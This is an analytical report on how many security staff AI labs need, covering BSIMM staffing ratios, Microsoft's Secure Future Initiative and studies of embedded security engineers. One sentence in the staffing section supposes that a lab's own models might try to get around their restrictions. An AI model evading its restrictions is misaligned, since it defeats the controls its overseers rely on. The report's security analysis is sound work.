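Suppose a company has 3,000 employees, including 1,000 developers. It employs 10 software security specialists and 60 other security staff. It also has 15 security contractors and 30 security champions.

| What the ratio counts | People counted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Software security specialists, per 100 developers | 10 | 1.0 |
| Specialists and champions, per 100 developers | 40 | 4.0 |
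| All security employees, per 100 developers | 70 | 7.0 |
| All security employees and contractors, per 100 developers | 85 | 8.5 |
| All security employees, per 100 employees | 70 | 2.3 |

Each ratio is accurate, and the highest is more than eight times the lowest. BSIMM's main ratio corresponds to the first row. IANS and Artico Search count contractors when they measure team growth. In May 2025, 5.2 percent of Anthropic's employees worked in security. That figure is closest to the last row, but it also includes "security-adjacent" roles. Comparing it directly with BSIMM's 0.69 would greatly overstate Anthropic's relative security staffing.

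Company size also makes a difference, as the BSIMM figures show. A survey that includes many start-ups will produce a higher average than a survey of banks, even if people at every start-up feel short-staffed.

### One security engineer per 100 developers

A popular rule of thumb is that a company needs one security engineer for every 100 developers. It seems to come from the first BSIMM results. *Positive impact of an SSG* (Migues, 2009), a message sent to a secure coding mailing list in March 2009, put the average at "a little under 100:1". That was the ratio of developers and testers to members of the software security group, so the original "100" included testers as well as developers.

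The evidence came from the nine companies in the first study. According to slides by Cigital (2009), a software security consultancy, the researchers picked them from 35 known large-scale programmes. The average group had 41 people and the smallest had 12. All nine companies were already known for taking software security seriously, and none was small.

The ratio changed little as the study grew. Across 26 firms, the average was 1.13 percent of developers, according to an article on InformIT, a technical publishing site. The study measured only how big the groups were, though the researchers joked that they "used to guess" how big a group should be and now knew. Only one of the 26 firms had fewer than 100 developers. At 30 firms, the average was still just over 1 percent, but individual firms ranged from 0.05 to 2.6 percent, a more than fiftyfold difference, according to a second InformIT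 article.

The average was one specialist per 75 developers in the ninth edition and one per 73 in the tenth, according to Security Boulevard's *[Infographic] BSIMM10 by the numbers* (2019). By BSIMM14, the mean was one per 26. The ten extreme firms account for much of that jump, but some of it is probably real, because the average group grew from 13 people to 20 even excluding the largest group. The median large firm in BSIMM14 had one specialist per 145 developers, so it didn't meet the rule.

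There seems to be no published evidence that companies that follow the rule suffer fewer breaches. A BSIMM score counts how many of 126 security activities a firm carries out, so it measures effort, and higher ratios are not obviously linked to higher scores either. The lowest-scoring fifth of firms in BSIMM14 averaged 3.8 specialists per 100 developers, almost exactly the same as the other firms. Company size may obscure a real benefit, since small firms can easily have both high ratios and few formal activities. Firms with champions score higher, but Black Duck says it cannot tell whether the champions lead to the higher scores or the reverse.

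Black Duck also says that BSIMM describes what organisations do, not what they should do. The rule of thumb turns that description into a recommendation. It is useful for spotting a company far out of line with its peers, but it can't show that the peers have enough people.

### A lab with 2,000 technical staff

A hypothetical lab with 2,000 technical staff would be close to the BSIMM14 average of 2,059 developers per firm. Its low, middle and high cases can use the survey's median ratio for large firms, mean ratio for large firms and mean ratio for all firms, respectively. The one-per-100 rule would give 20 people, between the low and middle cases.

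| Case | Specialists per 100 technical staff | Software security group | Whole security team, rough estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.69 | 14 | 92 |
| Middle | 1.61 | 32 | 215 |
| High | 3.87 | 77 | 516 |

The last column estimates the size of the whole security team by dividing the software security group by 0.15. In the IANS and Artico Search survey, application security and product security together take about 15 percent of what companies spend on security software, and the estimate makes the strong assumption that companies divide their staff in the same way. They may well divide it differently, because some kinds of security work need expensive tools and others need mostly people. If software security specialists made up 30 percent of the team, every figure in the column would halve.

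The high case is also hard to believe for a lab of this size. It implies a security team of 516, equal to a quarter of the lab's technical staff, and it relies on a ratio heavily influenced by very small companies.

The most useful lab figure to set beside these is Anthropic's 5.2 percent. Applying it to the imaginary lab takes three more assumptions:

- The lab has 3,000 employees in total, so two-thirds are technical.
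- Its share of security staff is the same as Anthropic's was in 2025.
- "Security-adjacent" roles count as security staff, and all technical staff count as developers.

The lab would then have 156 security staff, between the low and middle estimates for a whole team. At 10 percent, the top of the range Anthropic expected to need, it would have 300, well above the middle estimate. If the lab had 4,000 employees, 5.2 percent would be 208, almost exactly the middle estimate.

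On these assumptions, Anthropic's security staffing in 2025 looks fairly ordinary for a technology company. This conclusion could easily change, because halving the figures in the last column would make the same 156 people look like a generous number. It also doesn't cover Anthropic after its 2026 staff transfers.

### Reasons a lab might need more, or fewer

The main reason for a lab to exceed the average is that it has more to lose from theft. A competitor that stole a typical software company's code would still need its customers, data and staff to make much use of it, but stolen model weights are usable almost immediately. Weights also attract state hackers, whom most companies in these surveys don't have to plan for. Jeffrey Ladish guesses that SL5 would take a third of a lab's total budget. That may be badly off, but it is so far above the industry average of 0.69 percent of revenue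 that even a large error would leave the average looking like a poor guide to spending on SL5.

Labs also have to guard against their own models. Most other companies don't build such models, and a security team set up for ordinary software can assume that the program it reviews won't try to get around its restrictions.

The ratio of security engineers to developers may be getting less meaningful for the same reason. It is useful when the number of developers roughly indicates how much code and how many access requests the security team has to handle. If each researcher directs ten AI agents, a lab with 2,000 technical staff could generate as much code and as many access requests as a much larger company did in 2023. Its security staff would fall behind even though the ratio stayed the same.

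Labs, however, have relatively few things to secure. The average BSIMM14 firm had 741 applications and the median firm had 121, many presumably with their own developers, suppliers and old code. A lab has few products and runs its research on a few large clusters. One good package mirror or approval service can protect every experiment, and a cluster with twice as many machines doesn't need twice as many people to write its network rules. The lower ratios at large firms are consistent with such economies of scale, although they could also mean that large firms underinvest in security.

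AI tools may help too, and labs have better access to them than anyone. In the 2026 IANS and Artico Search survey, 91 percent of security chiefs expected AI to make their teams more productive over the next year, and 69 percent named AI for security as their top priority for new money (Lagonsin, 2026, *AI tops cybersecurity spending as CISOs boost budgets*). The productivity gains are expected, not measured, and 81 percent also thought AI would create demand for new roles and skills. Some companies may be turning to AI because they can't afford more people. *AI the Top Priority for New Spend as Cyber Budgets Flatline* (Muncaster, 2026) described overall funding as flat, and *AI is now leading driver of new cybersecurity spending* (Jones, 2026) described funding growth as relatively modest.

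The case for more staff seems stronger. Central clusters leave a lab with fewer systems to protect, but a single mistake can expose everything, as OpenAI's shared package server showed. Having fewer systems mostly saves work on building controls, and saves much less on investigating alerts, judging exceptions and talking to researchers about new kinds of experiments.

A lab could get a better estimate by adding up that work than by copying a ratio. Keeping one person at an alert desk at all hours takes 168 hours a week, or about five full-time jobs after allowing for holidays and training. Reviewing renewals at the hypothetical lab with an 80 percent renewal rate takes one more. If the lab also wants an embedded security engineer in each of 15 research teams, it needs 21 people, which is more than the 14 specialists in the low case. That total doesn't include anyone to encrypt checkpoints,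 build sandboxes or review customer products.

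## Microsoft's Secure Future Initiative

Microsoft is probably the best-documented case of a technology company that officially put security ahead of speed. It did so in 2024, after hackers linked to the Chinese government stole US officials' email and a government panel blamed the company's management. Microsoft has since published four progress reports on the Secure Future Initiative, a security programme it announced in November 2023.

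### What the Cyber Safety Review Board found

In May and June 2023, the hackers got into the mailboxes of more than 500 people at 22 organisations, including the US commerce secretary and the American ambassador to China. They downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The State Department noticed the breach and alerted Microsoft.

The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) concluded that the intrusion was preventable. The board, a panel of US officials and private-sector experts, called Microsoft's security culture "inadequate" and said the company's decisions had given too little priority to security investment and rigorous risk management. It conceded that any one of the failings might be understandable, but based its verdict on the number of failings and on other large cloud companies having controls that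 Microsoft lacked.

One of those decisions resembles the choices labs face. Microsoft's staff used to manually replace the cryptographic keys that its login systems use to confirm users' identities. They stopped after a large cloud outage in 2021, and Microsoft did not prioritise building a system to replace the keys automatically. The hackers later used a key from 2016 that Microsoft had meant to retire in March 2021. Stopping may have seemed prudent, because customers notice an outage immediately, while an old key causes no visible trouble until somebody steals it. OpenAI's staff likewise reacted much faster to a broken package server than to forbidden internet access.

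The board wanted Microsoft's chief executive and directors to take charge of security themselves, publish a plan with deadlines and hold senior managers to it. It also advised them to consider giving new features lower priority until security had substantially improved, so that the two would not compete for resources. Microsoft's founder, Bill Gates, had told all employees in 2002 to choose security over features, but the board found that the company had since "drifted away" from this.

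### The equivalent of 34,000 engineers

In May 2024, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told employees in *Prioritizing security above all else* to "do security" if it conflicted with another priority. He accepted that this would sometimes delay new features or reduce support for old systems.

Microsoft's *SFI September 2024 progress report* (2024) put the resulting effort at "the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers". This figure measures working time, not the number of security specialists, so three developers who each spend a third of their time on security count as one full-time engineer. Microsoft had more than 100,000 engineers, product managers and designers at the time, and could have reached the total if they all spent about a third of their time on security. Microsoft did not explain how it counted the hours or whether it included routine security fixes.

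The figure has also changed meaning. In April 2025, Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) described it as 34,000 engineers working full-time for 11 months, or about 31,000 years of work. By then the initiative was more than 17 months old. If the figure covered all the work since the launch, the average was about 21,000 full-time engineers. More likely, Microsoft was repeating its estimate for the 11 months or so before the first report. The next update, Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025), raised the number to 35,000 in November but didn't state the period it covered.

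Microsoft had about 223,000 employees in June 2026, of whom 77,000 worked in product research and development. The 35,000 would equal 45 percent of that group, so most of the work must have come from ordinary product engineers. Unlike Anthropic's temporary transfers, the effort was still going on after two years.

At the median security engineer salary of $210,000 mentioned earlier, 31,000 years of work would cost about $6.5 billion. That is 2.3 percent of Microsoft's revenue for the year to June 2025, more than three times the average share of revenue spent on security in the IANS and Artico Search survey. The comparison makes Microsoft's relative spending look too high, though, because security budgets don't usually include product engineers' time.

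Microsoft calls the Secure Future Initiative (SFI) the largest cybersecurity engineering project in history. Thurrott's *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report*, on a news site that follows the company, rejected the claim because Microsoft had halted development of its main software for a security push 22 years earlier but did not do so this time. In its September 2024 report, Microsoft marked the board's advice about delaying features as "complete", but the pages it cited as evidence cover training, pay and management and don't mention any delayed features. The label may be literally accurate, since the board had only asked Microsoft to "consider" delays, but outsiders still can't tell how much speed the company gave up.

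### Security chiefs inside the divisions

Microsoft also appointed deputy chief information security officers. In September 2024 they covered 13 areas, including AI, gaming and the cloud service Azure. Microsoft had 14 deputies by April 2025 and had added three more functions by November.

A deputy responsible for an engineering division reports within that division. Deputies with company-wide duties, such as tracking threats, report to the chief information security officer. Together they form a council that sets priorities with the engineering leaders and is responsible for the company's overall cyber risk. In 2024 senior executives reviewed the initiative's progress every week, and the board of directors received an update every quarter.

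A deputy in a division learns about its plans early, as an embedded security engineer would, but is senior enough to argue with the people who make them. The arrangement's obvious weakness is that the deputy's own managers have products to ship. The council partly makes up for this by giving the deputy a way to raise a problem outside the division. Microsoft has not said whether a deputy can block a release.

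### Performance reviews and pay

Since July 2024, every employee's performance review has included security. Kathleen Hogan, then Microsoft's head of human resources, wrote in a memo that this was "not a check-the-box compliance exercise", according to Thurrott's *Microsoft Asks All of Its Employees to Prioritize Security*. The requirement could easily become one for the many employees whose work has little to do with security. Microsoft hasn't published how often it affects ratings or pay.

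Microsoft disclosed in its 2025 proxy statement, an annual document for shareholders, that security determined 10 percent of chief executive Satya Nadella's cash bonus for the year to June 2025. His target bonus was three times his salary, and stock made up 83 percent of his target pay. The bonus was therefore about 13 percent of his target pay, and the part tied to security was about 1.3 percent.

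The directors gave Nadella a security score of 140 percent, out of a possible 200. A score of zero would have reduced his bonus from 127 percent of its target to 113 percent. His stock award depended on revenue growth, adjusted for Microsoft's share performance, so a breach would affect the award only if customers left or the share price fell.

Nadella had accepted a much larger penalty the year before. Fortune (2024) reported that, at his request, the directors cut his cash bonus from $10.66 million to $5.2 million to reflect his accountability for security. The cut probably got employees' attention, but because it was voluntary, a future chief executive might not repeat it.

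### What Microsoft has measured

The table tracks several measures across the four progress reports. A tenant is a separately managed area of Microsoft's cloud with its own users and settings. Employees had created many tenants for tests. Phishing-resistant login uses methods that a fake website can't capture, such as a physical security key.

| Measure | September 2024 | April 2025 | November 2025 | July 2026 |
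|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unused tenants removed | 5.75 million | 6.3 million in total | 560,000 more | – |
| Unused applications removed | 730,000 | – | 83,000 more | 1.4 million |
| Phishing-resistant login | Enforced on production systems | 92% of employees' everyday accounts | 99.6% of employees and devices | 99.97% of user and device pairs |
| Keys for the two main login systems | In protected hardware, with automatic replacement | One system's signing service also moved to better-isolated machines | About 95% of the other's machines moved | – |
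| Success rate for fixing cloud flaws quickly | – | 73% | 72% | – |

The new key storage responds most directly to the board's findings. Keys in protected hardware are much harder to copy, and replacement is automatic, so staff no longer have to choose between keeping an old key and risking an outage to change it. Microsoft said in April 2025 that its improvements addressed the methods it "suspects" the 2023 hackers used. It could only suspect because, when the board finished its review, Microsoft still didn't know how they had obtained the key.

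Unused accounts can let attackers in. In January 2024 Microsoft disclosed that a Russian state group had read senior employees' email. The group got in through an old test account without multifactor login, according to TechTarget's *Microsoft SFI progress report elicits cautious optimism*. But the number of tenants removed is a poor measure of safety, because most of the six million may have been empty and harmless, and an attacker might need only one that Microsoft missed.

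Microsoft's login figures rose from 92 to 99.97 percent, but they are not directly comparable because Microsoft changed what it was counting each time. Even small gaps can matter at this scale. If each of Microsoft's 223,000 employees had one device, 99.6 percent coverage would leave about 900 employee-device pairs without strong login, and 99.97 percent would leave 67. That is a big improvement, provided the count includes forgotten accounts like the one the Russian group used.

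Microsoft's progress on its broader objectives has been slower. In April 2025, five of its 28 objectives were nearing completion and it had made significant progress on another 11. Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) lists three that have reached their target, three nearing completion and 12 with significant progress. The number with at least significant progress rose only from 16 to 18 in fifteen months. Microsoft may have made some objectives harder, since it says they can shift as threats change. Its success rate for quick fixes also stayed at just over 70 percent while it was covering more flaws.

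### Did Microsoft have fewer breaches?

These figures measure work done or the share of systems a control covers. They are useful for managing a programme because engineers can act on them every week, but they don't show whether attackers succeed less often.

A count of breaches would also be a flawed measure. Microsoft had more than 350 automated detections by July 2026, up from about 250 in November 2025, so it might find more intrusions even if fewer took place. Better evidence would be how long intruders go unnoticed, how often Microsoft discovers them before a customer does, and how far its own test attackers get each year.

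Later incidents are a reason for caution. In July 2025, hackers exploited flaws in SharePoint Server, document-sharing software that organisations run on their own machines. Microsoft's fixes from earlier that month were incomplete, so it had to release emergency updates while attackers were breaking into organisations around the world, including US government agencies.

The SharePoint attacks provide little evidence about Microsoft's work on its own accounts and keys, because the vulnerable servers belonged to customers. They are stronger evidence that Microsoft fell short on its promises to design products securely and fix flaws quickly, which are also part of the initiative. But one serious failure doesn't show that the programme achieved nothing. Microsoft sells a huge amount of old software and might have had more such failures without the programme.

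### What a lab could copy

The deputy system would suit a lab well. A lab could put a senior security officer in each of its main research groups, such as pretraining, RL and evaluations, and have the officers meet as a council. At OpenAI, such an officer might have connected the warnings of May and June 2026. The lab would need to go further than Microsoft has in public and state whether the officer can stop a run.

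Labs could also tie leaders' pay to security, as Microsoft does, but 1.3 percent of a leader's target pay is unlikely to outweigh the rewards for a successful model. A larger share would need a carefully chosen measure, since research leads who lost money whenever their team reported an incident would have a reason not to report incidents. Rewarding them for closing security exceptions on time would be safer, because the security team can check the dates itself.

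Microsoft's removal of old access is probably the part of its work that AI labs could most readily adopt. Deleting an abandoned account barely disrupts research, since nobody is using it. Keeping the number of abandoned accounts down is harder, as Microsoft's *Operationalizing security* acknowledges. After removing 5.75 million tenants, Microsoft removed another 1.1 million over the next fourteen months. Some of these may have been left over from the original backlog, and others may have fallen out of use since.

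Microsoft therefore gives new test tenants secure settings and a strict lifetime. It also cut the life of one type of access key for its engineering systems to seven days, reviews employees' access to those systems every 180 days, and uses software to find permanent access to production systems and remove it where possible. A lab that put similar limits on its exceptions would not depend on a tired reviewer to refuse each renewal.

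Microsoft also concluded that developers will work around a security rule that makes them less productive, much as Kirlappos and colleagues found among office staff. It wants every new security standard to save developers time as well. It surveys engineers on how they feel about security to see whether this is working, and treats their answers as an early sign of whether they will bypass controls. The score rose by nine points between early 2024 and November 2025, though Microsoft doesn't give the starting level. A lab could ask its researchers the same questions at little expense.

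An AI lab would need a proportionally smaller effort than Microsoft's. At the hypothetical lab with 2,000 technical staff, a third of them would be about 670 people, three times the middle estimate for its whole security team. Microsoft needed so much work partly because it had decades of old systems and acquired companies to clean up. Labs built most of their research clusters recently and should have far less to remove, although Anthropic had already accumulated old configurations and shared services by 2026.

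Most of Microsoft's engineers build products, which is more repetitive work than research. By September 2024, 85 percent of the automated processes that build its commercial cloud software used centrally managed templates. Researchers change their experiments too often for templates to cover as much of their work. Controlling outside software is difficult even for product teams. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) reports that default settings keep 83 percent of these build processes from using unapproved package sources, so about one in six apparently still lacked that protection more than two and a half years into the initiative.

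## Whether embedded security engineers change outcomes

Microsoft's deputy security officers and Anthropic's Security Labs both depend on the idea that security specialists achieve more inside other teams than in a separate department. There is little evidence for this. No published study seems to compare embedded security engineers with a central team of the same size. The closest study followed a single team for eight months without a comparison group.

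The available studies suggest that developers take security more seriously when someone applies it to the software they are working on. But a few hours of workshops may achieve some of the same effect for far less money than embedding an engineer.

### The claim and a trial that could test it

Hiring another security engineer will probably help a little wherever that person sits. But embedding the specialists a lab already has is worthwhile only if it leads to fewer flaws, faster repairs or less waiting for researchers than if they worked together as one team.

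Suppose a lab has five security specialists and 15 research teams, and each team would make ten serious security mistakes a year without help. If the specialists work as a central team and prevent a fifth of those 150 mistakes, they prevent 30. If each specialist joins a different research team instead, the other ten teams have no specialist. The specialists then have to prevent 30 of the 50 mistakes in their five teams, or 60 percent, to match the central team.

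That threshold is lower if the risk is concentrated in a few teams. If five teams account for 105 of the 150 mistakes, specialists embedded in those teams need to prevent only 29 percent of the 105. Which teams a lab covers could therefore matter as much as whether it embeds specialists at all.

A lab could test whether embedded security engineers change outcomes by randomly choosing which teams get one and which rely on the central security team. Both groups would get the same number of security hours. After a year, outside testers would spend equal time attacking each team's systems without knowing which arrangement it had. The lab would also record how long repairs took and how long researchers waited for approvals.

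Few labs have enough teams to test embedding in a trial. By a common rule of thumb, a trial needs about 16 ÷ *d*² teams in each group, where *d* is the effect divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much teams normally differ. Detecting a moderate effect (*d* = 0.5) requires about 64 teams per group. With seven per group, a trial could reliably detect only effects of about *d* = 1.5 or larger. If repairs take 30 days on average with a standard deviation of 10, embedding would have to roughly halve the repair time for the trial to be likely to detect the difference.

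A staggered trial would be more practical. Every team would eventually get an engineer, but on a randomly chosen date, so the lab could compare each team with its own earlier record and with teams still waiting for one. Moving engineers back and forth between teams would work less well, because researchers would remember what they had learned.

### One team with a security specialist

*An Analysis of the Role of Situated Learning* (Tuladhar, Lende and colleagues, 2021) is the study closest to the claim. A doctoral student worked as a software engineer at an American company three days a week for eight months, in a team with five main developers, one of whom was a security expert. Shortly after the student arrived, the company gave this expert part-time duties in a "virtual" security team with members from different product teams. The expert's role was therefore a cross between an embedded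 security engineer and a security champion.

For three months, the expert and a colleague worked through compliance checklists alongside their normal jobs, with no visible effect on the rest of the team. The expert then mapped the threats to each product and started meetings in which everyone scored the risk of each known flaw and had to defend their score. Developers began adding security checks to their own code, and one raised a possible flaw with another team.

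Repairs were slower. The team logged 15 security problems outside the checklists, approved work on eight and scheduled six. It then set two of those aside to work on customers' requests, so at most four of the 15 went ahead as planned. The expert could find problems but didn't control the schedule. At one meeting, after the team scheduled a few security tasks, the lead developer suggested adding "some real tickets".

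The expert had been on the team for more than 18 months and had reported some of the same problems before, without getting much attention, so sitting with the developers was evidently not enough. This time, managers had told the team to take security more seriously, the expert had official duties, and the new meetings involved everybody.

The study can't separate these causes. The student also had a security background, found one of the flaws and helped build demonstrations of possible attacks, so the team effectively had two specialists for part of the week. A company that embedded one engineer without the push from management might see much less change.

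### Outside reviews

Outside experts are a useful contrast to embedded engineers because they leave. *Penetration Tests a Turning Point in Security Practices?* (Türpe, Kocksch and Poller, 2016) followed 37 people at a large software company for a year. Consultants spent two months attacking the product and reported 56 flaws, 24 of them critical. They then ran a three-day workshop for 23 of the staff.

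The developers fixed about 77 percent of the flaws within two months of the workshop. That is a far better record than the embedded expert's, although the flaws and companies were different, and some of the expert's 15 problems may have emerged late in the study. One likely reason for the difference is that managers at the large company were tracking the number of open flaws and wanted it to fall.

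But the developers' habits barely changed. In interviews six to ten months after the workshop, they said they were more aware of security but could not point to specific changes in their routines. Nobody could name a person responsible for the product's security, and one developer said of extra security work that "if we did not do it, nobody would notice". Türpe and colleagues thought a dedicated role might have helped, but they did not study a team that had one.

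*Can Security Become a Routine?* (Poller et al., 2017) reached much the same conclusion. The group it followed treated flaws as defects to fix before a release and kept developing features as before. Its members admitted something needed to change but defended the way of working that prevented it. Poller worked on both studies, and they are so similar that they probably shouldn't count as independent evidence.

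Both studies support having someone stay after the review ends. They don't show that this person has to be a full-time specialist, or that a central team returning every month would do worse.

Lack of knowledge may not be the main obstacle to secure software. For *An Ethnographic Understanding of Software (In)Security* (2020), Palombo, Tabari and colleagues placed two doctoral students in a software company for a combined 18 months. They found that staff sometimes knowingly introduced or ignored flaws because different groups' responsibilities were hard to reconcile. One justification recorded in a poster from the same project, *Ethnographic Study of Secure Software Development Processes in a Real Company* (2019), was that attackers were unlikely to find a bug that had been there for years.

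Palombo and colleagues recommend that security experts work alongside developers. This is reasonable given what they saw, but they did not test it. The students were there mainly to observe, and their group at the University of South Florida also ran the study of the part-time expert.

### Workshops and security champions

Weir, Becker and colleagues tried a much cheaper approach in *Interventions for Long Term Software Security*. They gave six hours of workshops over three months to teams at three organisations: a company with about 50 employees, a tiny non-profit and a multinational. The teams played a game about security decisions, listed the threats to their own software and then met for follow-up sessions. The workshop leaders were not security experts.

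Each programme took about 15 hours of the facilitator's time, and the teams spent between 24 and 58 hours in total. Afterwards the first company added an automatic check for outdated or vulnerable components. Its developers also realised that their customers competed with one another and might try to see each other's data, so they began checking user permissions more carefully. Weir and colleagues interviewed the team leaders about a year later and concluded that the improvements had lasted.

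A specialist who works 1,700 hours a year could in theory run more than 100 workshop programmes in that time. An embedded engineer therefore has to achieve much more in one team than a workshop does to justify the time, though the engineer can also answer questions that arise months later.

Weir and colleagues said a parallel comparison group was impractical, so they compared each team with its starting point and its leaders' existing plans. They also designed the workshops, delivered them and judged the results mainly from interviews. Weir, Becker and Blair later ran a trial with more than 80 developers in eight organisations, scoring twelve aspects of how maturely they handled security (*A Passion for Security*, 2021). Teams improved notably even without specialists, though better practices don't guarantee fewer flaws.

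Evidence about security champions is weaker still. For *Facilitating Security Champions in Software Projects* (2023), Nguyen-Duc, Cruzes and colleagues surveyed 73 champions at Visma, a large Norwegian software company, and interviewed 11 people. Volunteers and appointed champions had different motives and did different work, and the company had trouble training and supporting them. Comparing teams with and without champions could easily mislead, because a team with a keen volunteer probably cared more about security to begin with.

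Nguyen-Duc and colleagues acknowledge that little is known about how effective security champions are, but the industry still recommends them. *Collaborative Application Security Testing for DevSecOps* (2022) collected advice from practitioners' webinars, which favoured both champions and embedded security staff. One argument was that shared teams settle who is responsible for security when developers don't want the job. That is a plausible reason to try embedding, but it is based on practitioners' descriptions of good practice, not measured results.

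### Surveys on early security work

Much of the case for embedding security engineers rests on the belief that security advice takes less work to act on when it comes early. DORA, a Google research programme on software delivery, is a common source for this belief. Its *Pervasive security* cites a 2016 survey in which high-performing teams spent 50 percent less time fixing security problems than low-performing ones. DORA recommends involving security staff from the design stage, inviting them to demonstrations and giving developers approved tools.

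The 50 percent figure compares high- and low-performing software teams, so it does not isolate the effect of early advice. High-performing teams may also have better testing, more money or simpler products. They could spend less time on repairs because they looked for fewer flaws. DORA warns that early involvement may require more security staff, whereas the claim about embedding concerns a fixed number of staff.

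A later survey by DORA (2022) found that culture was the biggest predictor of whether an organisation adopted good security practices. Organisations with high trust and little blame were significantly more likely to adopt them. Teams with weak security practices had 1.4 times the odds of high burnout. If 20 percent of teams with strong practices had high burnout, about 26 percent of teams with weak practices would.

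DORA also found that certain controls on outside software improved delivery only where teams had firmly established automatic merging and testing of their code. Some research teams may not have done this, since they often write code for a single experiment. The same controls could therefore speed up a product team but slow down a research team.

The monitoring company Datadog likewise reports that teams with better delivery performance tend to have stronger security. Datadog suggests that frequent releases may make it easier to install fixes, but well-run teams may just be good at both delivery and security.

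### Incentives and AI tools

The most rigorously designed study tested rewards. In *Security Incentivization*, Rass, Pinzger and colleagues (2026) divided 84 students on a software course into 14 teams. Some teams could earn bonus marks for improving their results on automated security scans, and the others were graded the same way without the bonus. The teams offered the bonus had significantly fewer security issues per line of code, by roughly a third on the usual reading of the statistical model.

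The experiment shows that researchers can run a controlled trial with about as many teams as a lab might have. Measuring each team repeatedly probably helped. But students whose incentive depends on a scanner may fix only what it detects. Rass and colleagues also counted some general code-quality issues, because these might become security problems later.

AI tools could take over part of an embedded engineer's work. In a pilot for *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026), eight doctoral students repaired security flaws with or without an AI assistant. Those using the assistant took an average of 13.8 minutes and passed 50 percent of the security tests, compared with 15.6 minutes and 44 percent without it. Eight students are far too few to establish such small differences, and the strongest current models might do much better. According to their comments, the participants knew little about the flaws,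 so they relied on the assistant and trusted its output. A specialist would still be useful for checking such repairs.

Weir and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Tabassum and colleagues, in which student developers learned more from a short code review with an expert than from an automated tool. The experiment predates today's AI assistants, so its result may no longer apply.

Developers often write the code weeks or months after a security review, and by then the agreed protections may exist only in a separate document. *How Dropbox uses MCP and Dash to close the design-to-code security gap* (Breitenbach and Mishra, 2026) describes Dropbox's attempt to use AI to bring those requirements into code review. An embedded engineer would do this partly from memory. If the tools work well, a central team could gain one of the main benefits of embedding without moving its engineers onto other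 teams.

### How far to trust the results

The table ranks the studies by how well their designs can establish a cause, strongest first. The studies with the best designs are among the least relevant to embedding security engineers.

| Study | Sample | Comparison | What it examined | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rass and colleagues | 84 students in 14 teams | Control group | Rewards for security | Fewer issues per line of code |
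| *Helpful or Harmful?* | 8 students | With and without AI | AI help with repairs | Small differences in a pilot |
| Weir and colleagues, both trials | 11 organisations | Mainly before and after | Workshops | Better practices |
| Tuladhar and colleagues | 1 team | None | Part-time specialist in the team | More awareness, few repairs |
| Türpe and colleagues | 37 people | None | Outside test and workshop | Most flaws fixed, habits unchanged |
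| Palombo and colleagues | 1 company | None | Causes of flaws | Staff knowingly accepted some |
| DORA | Industry survey | Strong and weak teams | Early security work | Less repair time in strong teams |
| Nguyen-Duc and colleagues | 73 champions, 11 interviews | None | Champions' experience | Motives and tasks varied |

Interviews can show what people find difficult, but they rarely show how much an arrangement helped. *Challenges in Developing Secure Software* (2025), based on interviews with 19 specialists at 12 German companies, states that it cannot prove cause and effect.

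Self-selection makes industry comparisons especially hard to interpret. A company that can afford an embedded engineer in every team can probably also pay for good tools and give its staff enough time for repairs. It may have started embedding people because its managers already cared about security, which would make embedding look more effective than it is, or because it had just suffered a breach, which would make embedding look harmful. DORA's finding about culture suggests that the bias from managers who already cared is real, since trust seems to encourage good security practices and may also reduce flaws in other ways.

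The number of flaws found is an equally poor guide. Suppose a team's software has 100 flaws and a central reviewer finds 20 of them. An embedded engineer then helps the team reduce the total to 60 and finds 30 of those. The count rises from 20 to 30, which looks worse, even though undiscovered flaws fall from 80 to 30.

Repair times can also mislead, because a team can improve its average by quickly fixing trivial flaws and leaving the hard ones open. *Assumptions to Evidence* (2025), a study of packages in the public npm software collection, found that code review and several other practices were strongly associated with better security outcomes. It called for data over longer periods and for measures beyond flaw counts and repair times. Having outside testers attack each system for the same number of hours would avoid much of the problem, but it would be expensive.

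### How embedding could help or harm

The best argument for embedding security engineers is that they can challenge a design before anyone builds it. The expert in Tuladhar and colleagues' study did this when an important customer wanted access to hidden settings. The proposed design could have let an attacker run commands or gain extra permissions. In the discussion that followed, the team discovered that it had overestimated how much access the feature needed, and shelved the design.

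Local knowledge also makes advice more practical. The same expert and the lead developer worked out why a secret key was on a public server. The company had once used the server to install its product over the network and still used it for internal tests. The two moved the key's installation script to an internal machine without disrupting those tests. A central reviewer might have found the key just as easily but would have needed longer to learn what depended on it.

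Trust may help too, because people are more willing to mention an awkward workaround to a colleague than to an inspector. Tuladhar and colleagues record developers joking that the expert was now the "security police", but also asking the expert for advice. Even with a friendly colleague, though, people may not be candid if admitting a problem could delay their team's release.

The same closeness can weaken an engineer's judgement. Developers in this team sometimes knew how to fix a security problem but left it alone, possibly because they lacked time or thought customers wouldn't notice. When a change was urgent, the team occasionally skipped most of its code review. An embedded engineer who shares the team's deadlines, and perhaps its bonuses, will feel the same pressure.

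Embedded engineers can also become isolated, with nobody nearby to check their advice or fill in when they are away. If a team's only specialist is absent for six weeks a year, the team has no cover for more than a tenth of the time.

### Whom the engineer should report to

A mixed arrangement is meant to keep the benefits of both models. The engineer sits with a research team and helps plan its experiments but reports to a manager in the security department. That manager sets the engineer's pay, arranges cover and can take up disputes that the engineer would find awkward to pursue with teammates. Microsoft's divisional deputies instead report inside their divisions.

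None of these studies compares reporting lines, so the case for the mixed arrangement rests mostly on common sense. One drawback is that the engineer answers to one person for security but has to satisfy another every day. Researchers may also become more guarded if they know that the engineer's manager can stop their work.

The part-time expert's experience suggests that who sets the schedule may matter more than where security engineers sit in the organisation. Each week, managers, a sales representative and the lead developers decided which problems to fix, and they often passed over security tasks because the tasks were large and customers couldn't see the benefit. A lab could avoid having this debate every week by reserving a fixed share of each team's time for security repairs. It should also name someone to settle disagreements between the embedded engineer and the research lead.

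A lab could also guard against divided loyalty by moving engineers to a new team every year, so that they don't become too attached to one group's deadlines. But after more than 18 months, the expert in the study still lacked detailed knowledge of parts of the product, and some of the proposed solutions didn't fit it. Yearly moves might therefore remove engineers just as they became most useful. Longer postings with regular reviews by the central team seem a better compromise.

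### The missing evidence from research organisations

There seems to be no public study of how embedded security engineers affect outcomes at AI labs or other research organisations. Anthropic's Security Labs is the closest thing to a trial, but it tests strict controls more than staffing arrangements.

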